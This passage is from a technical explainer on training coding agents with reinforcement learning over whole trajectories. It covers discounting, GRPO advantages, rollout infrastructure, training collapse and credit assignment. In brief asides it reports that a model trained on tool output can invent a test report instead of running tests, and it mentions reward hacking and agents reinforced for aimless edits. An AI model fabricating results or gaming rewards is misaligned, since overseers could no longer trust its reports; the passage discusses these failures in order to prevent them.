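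Even if developers split a forty-turn transcript into forty training examples, each with all the earlier turns in its prompt, the objective is still $J_{\text{single}}$. The model learns to take account of earlier turns, but each response gets no credit or blame for what comes after it.

### A quick patch or a general design

Suppose an agent can respond to a request with a quick patch or with a more general design, and that two more turns of related work follow. The rewards are invented:

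| First response | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Return at γ = 0 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| General design | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The patch wins if only the first reward counts, and the design wins by a full point if all three count equally. The two returns are equal when

$$1.0 + 0.3\gamma + 0.3\gamma^2 = 0.8 + 0.9\gamma + 0.9\gamma^2$$

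This simplifies to $\gamma^2 + \gamma = \tfrac{1}{3}$, so $\gamma$ is about 0.26. The design is therefore better even under very heavy discounting.

Suppose the model writes each response half the time. Many reinforcement learning methods score a response by its advantage, meaning how much better it did than average. In single-turn training the average is 0.9, so the patch has an advantage of +0.1 and the design −0.1, and the model learns to write more patches. With whole trajectories and $\gamma = 1$, the average is 2.1, so the patch has an advantage of −0.5 and the design +0.5, and the model learns to write more designs. Adding more single-turn data would only push the model further toward the patch.

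The result depends on what the agent does at turns 2 and 3, because $V^\pi$ is the expected return under its current policy. If the agent learned to repair the patch well enough to earn 0.9 at each of those turns, the patch would return 2.8, more than the design. When a good next response can always make up for a bad one, which is called one-step recoverability, omitting the term does little harm. Training on trajectories could therefore raise the agent's return through better designs or better repairs.

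If turns 2 and 3 instead belong to a task that arrives next month, they fall outside the episode, so trajectory training would also favour the patch.

### When the label already looks ahead

However, the score for a single response may already account for later turns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that RLHF for chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 treats each turn as a separate bandit problem, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. They call this decision unexplained, since a conversation is sequential. Yet the method works well, which they attribute to people not rating responses the way the standard theory assumes.

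The standard theory says that raters add up the rewards within the piece of behaviour they are shown. Knox and colleagues give an example in which each step towards a goal costs one point. Two routes of two steps each have the same total cost, but one of them ends much nearer the goal. By the standard theory a rater should be indifferent, but most people would prefer the route that ends nearer. On the alternative theory, raters judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. For a single action, this is the optimal advantage:

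$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The stars mean that the agent acts optimally from then on. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every other action.

In the patch-or-design example, assume that the listed later rewards are the best that can follow each response. With $\gamma = 1$, the optimal advantage is 0 for the design and −1.0 for the patch. If a rater's labels reflect these numbers, a model that greedily maximises the score of each response will choose the design. The training algorithm and code are unchanged, and $\gamma$ can stay at 0, because the rater's score already accounts for the later rewards.

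This shows that single-response training need not produce myopia. Whether it does in practice depends on how raters judge responses, and the evidence on that is weaker. Knox and colleagues ran their experiments in small grid worlds with artificial preferences generated from the advantage theory, so the experiments show what follows if raters judge this way. The evidence that people do comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which the advantage theory fitted a set of human preferences better than the standard theory did. They also say that it does not describe all human preferences.

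A rater could often judge well how a code change will affect later work. An experienced maintainer comparing two fixes to the billing program would notice that one of them duplicates the rounding rule, and might know that the company plans to bill in yen. In the job-schedule library from SWE-Maintain, a reviewer who knew the project might have preferred the developer's module-wide fix, even though the agent's narrow fix got the same test results at the time.

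Rating a turn is much harder when its consequences depend on something the rater can't see. A rater who sees only the edit to `invoice.py` can't know that `refund.py` contains a second copy. Exploratory turns are harder still to rate, because the value of searching for "discount" depends on what the search finds. At turn 3 of a fifty-turn task, the rater would have to predict how this particular model will handle the next forty-seven turns. The optimal advantage doesn't depend on that prediction, since it assumes perfect play afterwards. A rater who imagines an expert finishing the job may prefer an ambitious design that the model will leave half-built.

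The objection is weakest where tests provide the score. A test suite that checks only present behaviour gives the patch and the design the same mark, however expert its author. Some developers deliberately include foresight in the score. MONA, for example, a method for limiting reward hacking, optimises one step at a time but adds to the reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

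### Preferences between whole conversations

Another option is to have raters compare complete conversations, as Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) do in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*. They use these preferences to train every turn, and treat ordinary RLHF as the special case with a horizon of one turn. They compare whole conversations because a response can look worse than it is until the rater sees what follows. For example, a chatbot that asks the user for more details has not answered the user's question, but those details may lead to a much better answer two turns later.

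The test used a simulated teacher who has to explain a topic to a simulated student and discover how the student prefers to learn, such as through discussion or hands-on activities. Google's Gemini Ultra provided the preference labels in place of human raters. The agents were small T5 models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

Two of Shani and colleagues' comparison methods come close to testing the objection about far-sighted labels. In one, the labelling model compared two responses at a single turn and was told to judge their effect on the whole conversation. In the other, they continued the conversation from each response to its end and labelled as better the response that led to the better ending. The second method gives the labeller information about how each response affects later turns, at least for the version of the model used to collect the data.

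Training on whole conversations did better than both alternatives. With RLHF used throughout, a judge model preferred the conversation-trained teacher to the first alternative about 60 percent of the time and to the second about 59 percent. Gemini Ultra, as judge, preferred it to the first alternative 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 82 percent for the larger. A different algorithm, which compares the model's own conversations with each other during training, widened the lead further, but that result mixes the effects of longer feedback and a new algorithm.

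The two single-turn methods were almost tied, at 51.5 to 48.5 percent. Seeing how the conversations ended was no more useful than asking the labeller to imagine it, so poor foresight in the labels can't fully explain the gap. Shani and colleagues suggest that labels about the future go out of date as the model changes during training. For example, asking the student a question helps little until the teacher has learned to use the answer. Another suggested cause is that single-turn labels only compare responses to the same conversation so far, and never compare whole approaches.

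These results suggest that far-sighted labels on single responses do not fully replace feedback on trajectories. The results come from small models in simulated lessons, with labels from another model, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence of what to expect in coding.

### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that language-model agents are short-sighted because of how they reason, regardless of their training. They argue that an agent reasoning step by step follows a greedy policy. At each state $s$, it gives every action $a$ a local score $\hat{u}(s,a)$, such as how plausible the step looks, and takes the action with the highest score. They prove three propositions about such agents.

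1. **A greedy agent can do arbitrarily badly.** Suppose the score ranks the patch above the design. One can then construct an environment in which the patch leads to nothing and the design leads, one step later, to a reward of any size $M$. The greedy agent gets 0.
2. **Considering more options does not fix this.** Beam search keeps the best $B$ partial paths instead of only one, but still ranks them by their local scores. If $B + 1$ useless actions score 1 and the good action scores 0, the search drops the good action at the first step.
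3. **Looking one step further can fix it.** In the same kind of environment, an agent that simulates each action and the step after it sees the reward $M$ and chooses correctly.

The proofs are short and correct, although "one step" has to mean one step beyond the action itself. In the paper's appendix, a depth of 1 covers only the action's own reward, so an agent with that depth would still fail. The appendix also shows that an agent with limited lookahead can miss rewards. With a horizon of $H$ steps and a lookahead of $k$, the worst-case loss is at least $\lfloor (H-1)/(k+1) \rfloor$ times the largest possible reward. For example, an agent that looks 3 steps ahead in a 41-step task can miss ten such rewards.

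The propositions show less about language models than the paper's title suggests. Wang and colleagues assume nothing about how $\hat{u}$ relates to the future, and they choose the environment after fixing the score, so they can always construct one in which the score fails. If $\hat{u}$ were the optimal advantage for the environment, the greedy agent would be optimal, as Knox and colleagues say. How well a greedy agent does with a real model's scores therefore depends on how much information about the future those scores contain, which a worst-case proof can't determine.

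Wang and colleagues measured myopia using question answering on knowledge graphs, where an agent starts at one entity and follows links until it reaches the answer. They gave the agent a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a valid path, so failures could not come from missing information. They then identified "myopic traps" at the first step. A trap is a link that has one of the top local scores but leads to a region where the answer is out of reach or much further away, even though a better link was available.

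Their own method, FLARE, adds planning while the agent runs. It simulates several possible paths, by default up to three steps deep, and has a language model compare them. It uses the comparisons to rate each path's first action, takes the best one, and then plans again from the new state.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Short lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell into a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
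| Average step at which the agent first went wrong | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Still reached the answer after going wrong | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Simulating the future clearly helped the agent avoid traps and recover from errors. But the 55.6 percent is not an estimate of how often language models are myopic. Wang and colleagues selected the traps for their high local scores and programmed the single-step agent to pick the highest local score, so it was bound to fall into many of them. A model that reasons freely might use a prediction about later turns to choose its next step, for example by writing "refunds may use the same rounding, so check `refund.py` first".

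The setting also limits what the result implies for coding. The diagnosis used Llama 3.1 8B by default, a small model by current standards. Simulating a step along a link in a graph takes little compute, while simulating an edit may mean running a large test suite. A coding agent that notices a bad edit can usually undo it, so early mistakes are less final than Wang and colleagues' account of irreversible commitments implies.

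FLARE's own results also suggest that foresight doesn't have to come from search at run time. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, FLARE succeeded on 77.8 percent of tasks, compared with 61.3 percent for the same kind of agent without planning. An agent trained with reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting but had no explicit search, reached 77.4 percent, less than one task behind FLARE on a sample of 200.

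## How reinforcement learning on full trajectories is run, and what it costs

The return of an early turn depends on what the current model does afterwards, so training on full trajectories requires the model to repeatedly attempt whole tasks in working copies of real software. Running these attempts accounts for most of the difficulty and cost.

### One training step

Suppose the billing bug is in the training set. A training step would go roughly like this:

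1. The training software picks a batch of tasks. Each task has a problem description, a snapshot of the repository and a set of hidden tests.
2. For each task, the current model makes several independent attempts, or rollouts.
3. Each rollout runs in its own sandbox, an isolated machine or container where the agent can edit files and run commands without affecting anything else.
4. When the agent submits or runs out of turns, the software runs the hidden tests on the final code. The reward is usually 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
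5. The software compares the rewards within each group of rollouts and computes an advantage for each one.
6. It adjusts the model's weights so that the responses in better-than-average rollouts become more likely and those in worse ones less likely. The next step starts with the updated model.

*DeepSWE* (2025), by Together AI and the Agentica research team, describes training steps of 64 tasks with 8 rollouts each, so 512 containers ran at once. The combined load from these containers and other experiments running in parallel crashed Docker, the program that managed the containers, and the team had to spread them over a cluster of machines.

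A trajectory contains both the model's commands and their output. Step 6 must leave the output out of the update because only the commands are the model's own choices. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a model trained on the output as well learns to imitate its tools. It might then invent a test report instead of running the tests.

Separating the two is difficult because the software around the model may shorten or reformat the history between calls. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore records the model's tokens and their probabilities as the model writes them, and drops any part of a trajectory that it can't match reliably to this record.

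### GRPO with numbers

Step 5 needs an estimate of what the agent would normally have achieved on the task. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, called a critic, to supply it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the average of the group instead. If rollout $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

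where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts on the billing bug score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each failed rollout has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

| Successes in a group of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
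|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |

Every token that the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. In the successful rollout, the first search for "discount" gets +1.73, and so does the final edit. The reward at the end therefore trains the earliest choices with the same weight as the last ones, which amounts to a discount factor of 1. A pointless command in the same rollout also gets +1.73. Useful commands appear more often in successful rollouts, so these errors tend to cancel out over many groups, though slowly. Methods that assign credit to single steps are meant to speed this up.

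The update also limits how far the model can move on the evidence of one batch. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability when the rollout took place. The objective for that token is

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}\big)$$

For a token that had a probability of 0.10, limits of 0.2 on decreases and 0.3 on increases correspond to probabilities of 0.08 and 0.13. If the token's advantage is positive, raising its probability above 0.13 no longer improves the objective. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 doesn't improve the objective either.

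Some developers leave out the division by $\sigma_R$. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that dividing can magnify trivial differences when every rollout in a group is equally correct. Suppose four rollouts all pass the tests, but a small length penalty leaves them with rewards of 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. The standard deviation is then 0.0043, and the shortest rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had been the only one to pass. Without the division, its advantage is 0.0075, compared with 0.75 if it had been the only one to pass.

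### An open example

Golubev and colleagues at Nebius, a cloud computing company, describe the whole process from data to final scores. They started with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python repositories and kept 7,249. They removed tasks with unclear descriptions or broken tests, and tasks whose reference solution changed more than seven files or at least 500 lines. To find unreliable tests, they ran each test suite 50 times and dropped the tasks whose results varied.

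Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 11.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. The model's main problem was formatting. It often described the right command but wrote it in a form the software couldn't run, or issued several commands in one turn. They ran the model ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests, and trained it to imitate them, skipping the turns that caused formatting errors. This raised the score to 20.5 percent before any reinforcement learning.

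Reinforcement learning then ran for more than 100 iterations in two stages, using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, with ten rollouts per task.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Context length in tokens | 65,000 | 131,000 |
| Maximum turns | 40 | 80 |
| Tasks in the pool | 7,249 | 2,028 |
| Tasks per iteration | 300 | 100 |
| SWE-bench Verified afterwards | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| SWE-rebench, May tasks | 36.5% | 35.0% |
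| SWE-rebench, June tasks | 31.2% | 31.7% |

The last two rows use newer tasks that were not in the training set. On these, the first stage clearly improved on the starting scores of 22.5 percent for the May tasks and 21.0 percent for the June tasks. The second stage produced no improvement clearly larger than the margin of error. Its 3.3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified also can't be attributed to training alone, because the first-stage model was tested with only 65,000 tokens of context and the final model with 131,000. These results are therefore weak evidence that doubling the length of the training episodes improved the agent.

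The reward has a detail that matters for short-sightedness. From the tenth turn on, Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the number of turns $|\tau|$:

$$R_{\text{length}}(\tau) = \frac{10 - |\tau|}{T_{\max} - 10}$$

With a maximum $T_{\max}$ of 40, each turn after the tenth lowers the reward by 1/30 of a point. A fix that takes 25 turns earns 0.5, and one that takes all 40 earns 0, the same as a failure within ten turns. At that rate, opening `refund.py` before editing is worth the extra turn only if it saves a later turn or raises the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points. With a maximum of 80 turns, the threshold falls to about 1.4 percentage points. The agent's average number of turns still rose considerably in the second stage, so it took longer over hard tasks despite the penalty.

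### Industrial runs

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with 1.04 trillion parameters. It first continued pretraining on code and then ran reinforcement learning on tasks meant to resemble its users' sessions, with the same tools as the finished product. Besides tests, the reward depends on whether the code is succinct and follows good engineering practice, with further terms for coding style, communication and careless tool use. There is also a length penalty that grows more slowly as a rollout gets longer, so an extra command adds less to the penalty in a long task than in a short one.

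On CursorBench, a private benchmark built from Cursor's own coding sessions, the score rose from 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 percent for Composer 2. How much of that gain came from reinforcement learning is unclear, because Composer 2 also had extra pretraining. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Cursor measured 65.1 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 73.7 percent for Composer 2. Kimi's developers had reported 73.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 using their own set-up.

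Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has since applied further reinforcement learning to models that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-1.7* that their gains are evidence against a ceiling on what such training can add. Two months later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) described a training run on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

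| Source | Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, after imitation | SWE-bench Verified | 20.5% | 39.0% |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42.2% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Pan and colleagues (SWE-1.7) | Kimi K2.7 Code | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% |
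| Cognition (SWE-2) | Kimi K3 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% |

*Du and colleagues' row is for one of three agent programs. With the other two, the score rose from 62.4 to 68.2 percent and from 57.2 to 66.6 percent.*

Training on whole trajectories evidently makes coding agents better at finishing tasks, including agents that were already strong. But a pass rate can rise because the agent plans better, repairs its mistakes better, or formats its commands correctly, so we can't tell from these scores whether the training reduces myopia.

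### Groups without a signal

If all the rollouts in a group fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. For a task that the agent solves with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is wasted with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, the chance of a wasted group is under 1 percent when $p$ is 0.5 but about 66 percent when $p$ is 0.05. A wasted group takes as much compute as any other. It also pushes the loss towards zero, which can mislead anyone monitoring the run. *What Broke & Why* warns against reading a loss near zero as a sign that the model has finished learning.

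All of an agent's attempts at a long task often fail, since one mistake can spoil an otherwise good attempt. Du and colleagues screened about 21,700 coding tasks by giving an agent four tries at each. The agent failed all four tries on 72.7 percent of the tasks and succeeded on all four on 13.4 percent. Du and colleagues trained only on the tasks it solved one to three times.

In a comparison of four pools of 951 tasks each, the agent improved when it trained on screened tasks but not when it trained on a random sample of unscreened ones. Agents trained on the full range of screened difficulty, or on the harder half, reached about 67 percent on the validation tasks, while those trained on the easier half reached 64 percent. Together AI's agent also barely improved when it trained on two other collections of tasks, where it often failed every attempt at a task.

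Screening doesn't solve the problem permanently, because the agent improves. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the share of wasted groups rose from 44.7 percent in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4 percent in the last, as the number of tasks that the agent always solved grew. To address this, Golubev and colleagues removed tasks between stages if the agent had never solved them or had solved them at least two-thirds of the time. Cursor kept selecting and creating harder tasks while training Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2.

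A length penalty can hide the problem because, under the published formula, a group in which every rollout fails still has unequal rewards if the rollouts differ in length. The shorter failures then get positive advantages, so training reinforces them.

Another approach is to reuse the good early turns of previous rollouts. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system that saves the files and the agent's transcript after every turn, so that new rollouts can branch off from the middle of an old one. If an agent found the cause of a bug in twenty turns and then got the edit wrong, later attempts can start from turn 20. In training on long coding tasks, this beat standard GRPO by 13.9 points across three benchmarks and cut the time per training step by 39.5 percent.

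### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the model finishes all the rollouts in a batch before its weights are updated. Golubev and colleagues chose this because every rollout then comes from the current version of the model. The drawback is that processors that finish early sit idle until the slowest rollout is done.

Du and colleagues found that in a synchronous screening run, the slowest tenth of trajectories took up about a quarter of all the working time. The run stalled 31 times at the end of a batch, usually for more than half an hour and once for well over two hours.

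In asynchronous training, new rollouts start as soon as old ones finish, and the weights change while rollouts are still running. In 7.5 hours, Du and colleagues completed three training steps synchronously and seven asynchronously. The synchronous run used slower processors for the weight updates; after correcting for this, they estimate 1.9 hours per synchronous step and 1.0 per asynchronous step. *MOLT* (2026), which presents another training framework, reports a 2.4-fold speed-up.

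Long rollouts can leave the training data stale. The model may have changed several times by the time a rollout ends, so the rollout shows what an older version would have done. This is especially a problem for training meant to teach foresight. Whether it is worth looking for a second copy of the rounding code depends on how well the agent would use what it finds, and an old rollout shows this only for an older version of the agent. Shani and colleagues suspected that labels about how a conversation would continue had the same weakness.

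Developers mostly try to keep the delay short. Du and colleagues allow rollouts to lag by at most one version of the model. Cursor loads new weights into rollouts still in progress, so that at least the later turns come from a recent version, and *Li²SAO* (2026) does this between turns. In such a trajectory, a newer version of the model has to continue from the early decisions of an older one.

### Histories that outgrow the context window

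When a transcript outgrows the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), agent software usually has a model summarize it and continues from the summary. A poor summary can omit something the agent needs later.

Cursor made the summary part of the training. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe how it works:

1. The model works until its context reaches a set length.
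2. The software inserts a request to summarise the context.
3. The model thinks about what to keep and writes a summary.
4. It continues from the summary, together with a record of its plan and the remaining tasks.

One rollout can go through this cycle several times, and the final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. Training therefore makes summaries more likely if they led to success and less likely if they caused a failure, for example by leaving out an important file.

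Cassano and Rush compared the trained model with a baseline that used a carefully written summarisation prompt thousands of tokens long. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for the baseline. They report that the trained model halved the errors caused by summarising, whether the limit was 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. In one test, an early version of the model worked for 170 turns on getting the video game Doom to run on an unfamiliar simulated processor, and eventually succeeded. During the task, it reduced more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000, including a list of what was still broken and what to try next.

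A summary doesn't fix any bugs itself, so it is only useful in later turns. The result is therefore some of the more direct evidence that rewards from later turns can train an agent to prepare for them, at least within one task. But it comes from the company that sells the model, and it doesn't separate the effect of those later rewards from the effect of simply practising summaries.

Some rollouts still hit a limit on length, turns or time, and developers disagree about what to do with them. Together AI leaves them out of the update because they can reinforce aimless editing. An agent may stumble on a correct patch early, fail to notice, and keep editing files at random until it runs out of turns. If its code still passes the tests, those random edits also get a positive advantage. In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, leaving these rollouts out prevented or delayed a collapse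 in reward.

Golubev and colleagues also warn against leaving overlong rollouts out of training. In their runs, these rollouts often came from an agent repeating the same commands in a loop. If training ignores them, the agent gets no penalty for looping and may do it more often. In small experiments, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving overlong rollouts out and kept them in.

These findings are compatible, because Together AI was worried about accidental successes and Golubev and colleagues about failures. Giving a reward of zero to every rollout that doesn't end in a deliberate submission would address both concerns. Du and colleagues exclude the 2 to 7 percent of rollouts that ended because a sandbox failed, but keep those in which the agent ran out of turns or tokens.

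### When training collapses

Sometimes an agent improves for a while and then its performance collapses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RAGEN*, using simple games and small models, mostly of half a billion parameters. The games included choosing between two slot machines, pushing boxes around a grid and crossing a slippery frozen lake. Early in training on the slot machines, the model reasoned about its choice in varied ways. Later it repeated the same phrases whatever the situation, a pattern the researchers call the "Echo Trap".

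The rewards within a group often became more alike before performance fell. On the frozen lake task with PPO, their spread dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't fall until about step 90. Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the starting positions where the rewards varied most. Keeping 75 percent of the positions delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50 percent prevented it throughout the run. The method helped less with GRPO.

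The *RAGEN* results are a warning about reinforcement learning on small models more than about long trajectories. The small model collapsed even on the slot-machine game, which lasts only one turn. A larger model, with 3 billion parameters, didn't collapse on a multi-turn shopping task, perhaps because it was already fairly good at the task.

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced another collapse to a handful of special tokens, which mark the start of a tool call and the end of a response. They trained models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters to complete multi-turn tasks with tools. With GRPO alone, the smaller model's average score fell from 3.5 to 0 and the larger model's from 12.5 to 1.5. The models began putting the special tokens in the middle of ordinary sentences, and eventually the smaller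 model wrote almost nothing else.

The collapsed 1.5B model still had its underlying ability. On a second benchmark, it scored 0 when it had to call tools in the format used in training, but 24.75 in a different format, close to the untrained model's 26. Alternating reinforcement learning with imitation of correct solutions prevented the collapse. The best versions reached 25.75 for the smaller model and 23.25 for the larger. But the smaller model then scored only 12 in the other format, so it had become dependent on the training format.

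Imitation training before reinforcement learning worked for Golubev and colleagues, but it did not prevent the 1.7B model's score from falling to 0. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces one cause of collapse to how training assigns credit to tool calls. It also studied small models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

When large models are trained, one program usually generates the rollouts and another updates the weights. The two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which makes the ratio $\rho$ wrong from the start. Golubev and colleagues had this problem when a software upgrade silently excluded unlikely tokens during rollouts. Scores rose at first, fell after 5 to 10 iterations, and recovered once they turned this filtering off.

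Kimi K2.5 and many other large models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. Cursor, like Du and colleagues, records which subnetworks were used during the rollout and reuses them in the update. Cursor also found that one faster, less exact method of division made training diverge after about a hundred steps. Pan, Baronio and colleagues name numerical drift and entropy collapse as two main problems in long runs. In entropy collapse, the model's responses lose their variety, as they did in *RAGEN*.

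Reward can fall even when the model hasn't got worse. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the validation reward dropped from 0.556 to 0.150 because a fault in setting up the tasks kept all but 60 of 172 rollouts from reaching the tests. In another run, all 1,024 rollouts stopped after one turn because the software couldn't read the model's tool calls.

### What the runs cost

| Source | Hardware | Scale of the run |
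|---|---|---|
| Together AI | 64 H100 GPUs | 6 days, about 200 steps |
| Golubev and colleagues | 128 H200 GPUs | More than 100 iterations |
| *Li²SAO* | 64 A800 GPUs, half for rollouts | Coding experiments |

Together AI's run used about 9,200 GPU-hours to train a 32-billion-parameter model. That figure excludes the machines that ran the containers, whose cluster could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores. Industrial runs are much larger. Cursor trained Composer 2 across data centres in several regions, and its sandbox system can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in one cluster.

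Du and colleagues timed 3,699 rollouts and found that an average one took about 15 minutes. The agent's work took 91.3 percent of that time, setting up the sandbox 2.3 percent and running the final tests 3.9 percent. With 2,699 tasks, eight rollouts per task and three passes through the data, a full run needs about 65,000 rollouts. Running them one at a time would take nearly two years. Even with many running in parallel, the processors that update the weights spent 41 percent of their time waiting for rollouts in one run and 66 percent in another.

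Each rollout also takes more compute as training goes on. In the first of those runs, the agent came to solve more tasks, but its average trajectory grew from 47 turns to 83 and from about 43,500 tokens to 90,900.

These costs limit which consequences the training can include. Golubev and colleagues left out large changes to keep the tasks manageable, and Together AI stopped the final tests after 5 minutes, although the official benchmark allows 30. In both projects and in Du and colleagues' runs, each episode ends with one patch. For the later switch to yen to affect the reward, an episode would have to include a second task on the same code. That would roughly double the length of each rollout, and a reward that required both tasks to succeed would leave more groups with no successes.

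## Assigning credit to single steps of a long trajectory

When training uses only the final result, every step in a rollout gets the same credit, so a pointless command in a successful rollout is rewarded as much as the fix, and good work in a failed rollout is penalized as much as the error that caused the failure. Suppose one of the three failed attempts at the billing bug began with a clean shared rounding function and failed because of a typo near the end. The function and the typo would both get −0.58.

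Credit assignment is working out which turns contributed to or detracted from the result. It matters for myopia because a reward at the end can teach an agent to look ahead only if training connects that reward to the early turns that helped produce it.

### Why early choices are hardest to credit

Averaging over many rollouts eventually corrects these errors, but how many it takes depends on how much a single turn affects the outcome. Suppose an agent solves a task about half the time, and one choice raises its chance of success by $\delta$. For that difference to equal two standard errors, training needs about $2/\delta^2$ rollouts with the choice and as many without it. A choice that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points needs 50 of each. If the task becomes ten times longer and each choice matters a tenth as much, the number rises to 5,000 of each.

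It is also harder to assign credit to early turns than to late ones. To judge turn 40 of a fifty-turn rollout, a training method can compare the result with what usually happens from that point on. This removes the effect of the first 39 turns and leaves only the luck of the last ten. No comparison made at turn 3 can remove the luck of the 47 turns that follow.

### Estimating the value of unfinished work

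The classic remedy is to learn the value function, $V(h)$, which is the expected return from history $h$ onwards. PPO's critic does this by predicting the returns that rollouts actually earned. The advantage of a turn is then

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

If the critic predicts a 40 percent chance of success before a turn and 70 percent after it, the turn gets about +0.3 credit even if the rollout later fails.

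This works only if the critic is accurate. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on maths problems. To get a reliable value for each reasoning step, it had the model finish the solution 256 times from that step. It then tested whether the critic scored the best of five possible next steps highest. For most of training, the critic did little better than guessing.

They replaced the critic by having the model finish the solution nine times from each intermediate step and using the share of correct answers as the value. In one of their examples, the chance of success was 0.4 before and after the first step, then 1.0 from the second step on, so the second step got +0.6 and all the others 0. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.0 percent with this method, compared with 42.8 percent with a critic and 36.4 percent with GRPO.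 Each training iteration took up to twice as long as with a critic, but the model needed so many fewer iterations that it passed the best score reached with a critic in about two-thirds of the time.

Resuming a maths solution only requires feeding the text back to the model. A coding agent also needs its files and running processes restored, and then must complete the rest of the task. Du and colleagues' rollouts took about 15 minutes each. Running nine continuations from every turn of a fifty-turn rollout would require 450 partial rollouts, or roughly 56 hours of agent time if they averaged half the full length. The estimates in the maths experiments were also least accurate near the start of a solution, where the continuations varied most.

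### Comparing actions taken from the same state

A cheaper method looks for comparisons in the rollouts that training has already collected. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, call theirs GiGPO. It works as follows:

1. Compute the usual advantage of each whole rollout, $A^E$.
2. Find states that occur more than once within the group of rollouts.
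3. For every action taken from such a state, compute the discounted return from that turn onwards.
4. Subtract the average return of all actions taken from the same state, which gives a step advantage, $A^S$. Dividing by the standard deviation is optional.
5. Train on the sum $A^E + \omega A^S$, where the weight $\omega$ is 1 in the experiments.

One of their examples comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. From a page of search results, an agent clicks the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another rollout, the agent goes from the same results page to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose the purchase comes one turn after the right click and three turns after the wrong one, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The returns are 0.90 for the right click, 0.73 for the wrong click and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their average, 0.54, gives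 step advantages of +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54.

The wrong click correctly ranks below the right one, but only because of the discount. It still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it.

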